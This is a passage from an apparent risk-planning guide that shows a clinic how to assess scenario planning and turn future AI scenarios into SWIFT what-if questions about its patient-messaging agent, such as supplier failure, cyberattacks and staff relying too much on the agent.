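Koessler and Schuett, citing the IEC catalogue, say there is little evidence that scenarios developed in this way occur, and they conclude that companies should not rely on them as predictions. This is sensible advice, but whether scenarios come true is a poor measure of the method's value, because planners deliberately build futures that contradict each other. At most one of the clinic's four scenarios can come true in full. A more useful measure would be whether people who use scenarios make better decisions than people who don't.

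The UK exercise offers only indirect evidence. The Government Office for Science says that the 2023 scenarios are in regular demand and that departments across government have used them. This suggests that officials find the scenarios helpful, but it doesn't show that they improved any policy. Shell's success is also weak evidence, since few people would remember its scenarios if the price of oil had stayed the same.

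A fair test would give the same decision to two similar groups, only one of which worked through scenarios, and compare how well their plans held up. This could take years. The clinic can run a more modest test by asking everyone to write down their preferred plan before and after the workshop. If nobody changes their plan, the workshop probably had little influence. The clinic would still have to judge whether any new plan is better.

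### Turning a future into what-if questions

A SWIFT team often struggles to think of questions about external influences, because nobody in the room works outside the organisation. The leader can help by reading out a detail from a ready-made scenario as if it were already true and asking how it would affect the system. The questions below are invented, but the details come from the 2026 scenarios.

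| Scenario | Detail | What-if question for the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Many start-ups collapse after a market correction | What if the firm that built the agent goes bankrupt and its servers stop on a Friday afternoon? |
| Open Frontier | Criminal groups launch frequent cyberattacks | What if attackers lock the clinic out of its appointment software for a week? |
| Augmented Growth | Many workers depend on AI and struggle when it fails | What if the agent stops and the newest receptionist has never answered a message by hand? |
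| Transformation Economy | People overrule AI less and less | What if the nurse stops calling patients whose symptoms the agent describes as probably harmless? |
| Take-Off | People rely heavily on AI for advice | What if a man with chest pain asks his own chatbot first and writes to the clinic only the next day? |

The questions about the newest receptionist and the nurse fit better under manual fallback and staff mistakes than under outside events. As with a checklist, the leader should save these details until after the brainstorm.

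Any of these events could happen before 2030. The supplier could go bankrupt next month, so that question belongs in the log now, with safeguards and a recommendation. For an event that still seems distant, the clinic can choose a warning sign instead. It could add a tick box to its message form to show that a patient's AI agent wrote the message, and hold a new SWIFT session when such messages reach 20 a day, or 5 per cent of the total. Some agents won't tick the box, so the true share could be higher.

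The SWIFT log can also supply driving forces for the next scenario workshop. The manager can look through the safeguards column for anything that depends on an outside organisation, such as the supplier's promise to give 14 days' notice of a new model. That promise is useful only while the supplier is in business, so the supplier's finances belong on the list of driving forces.
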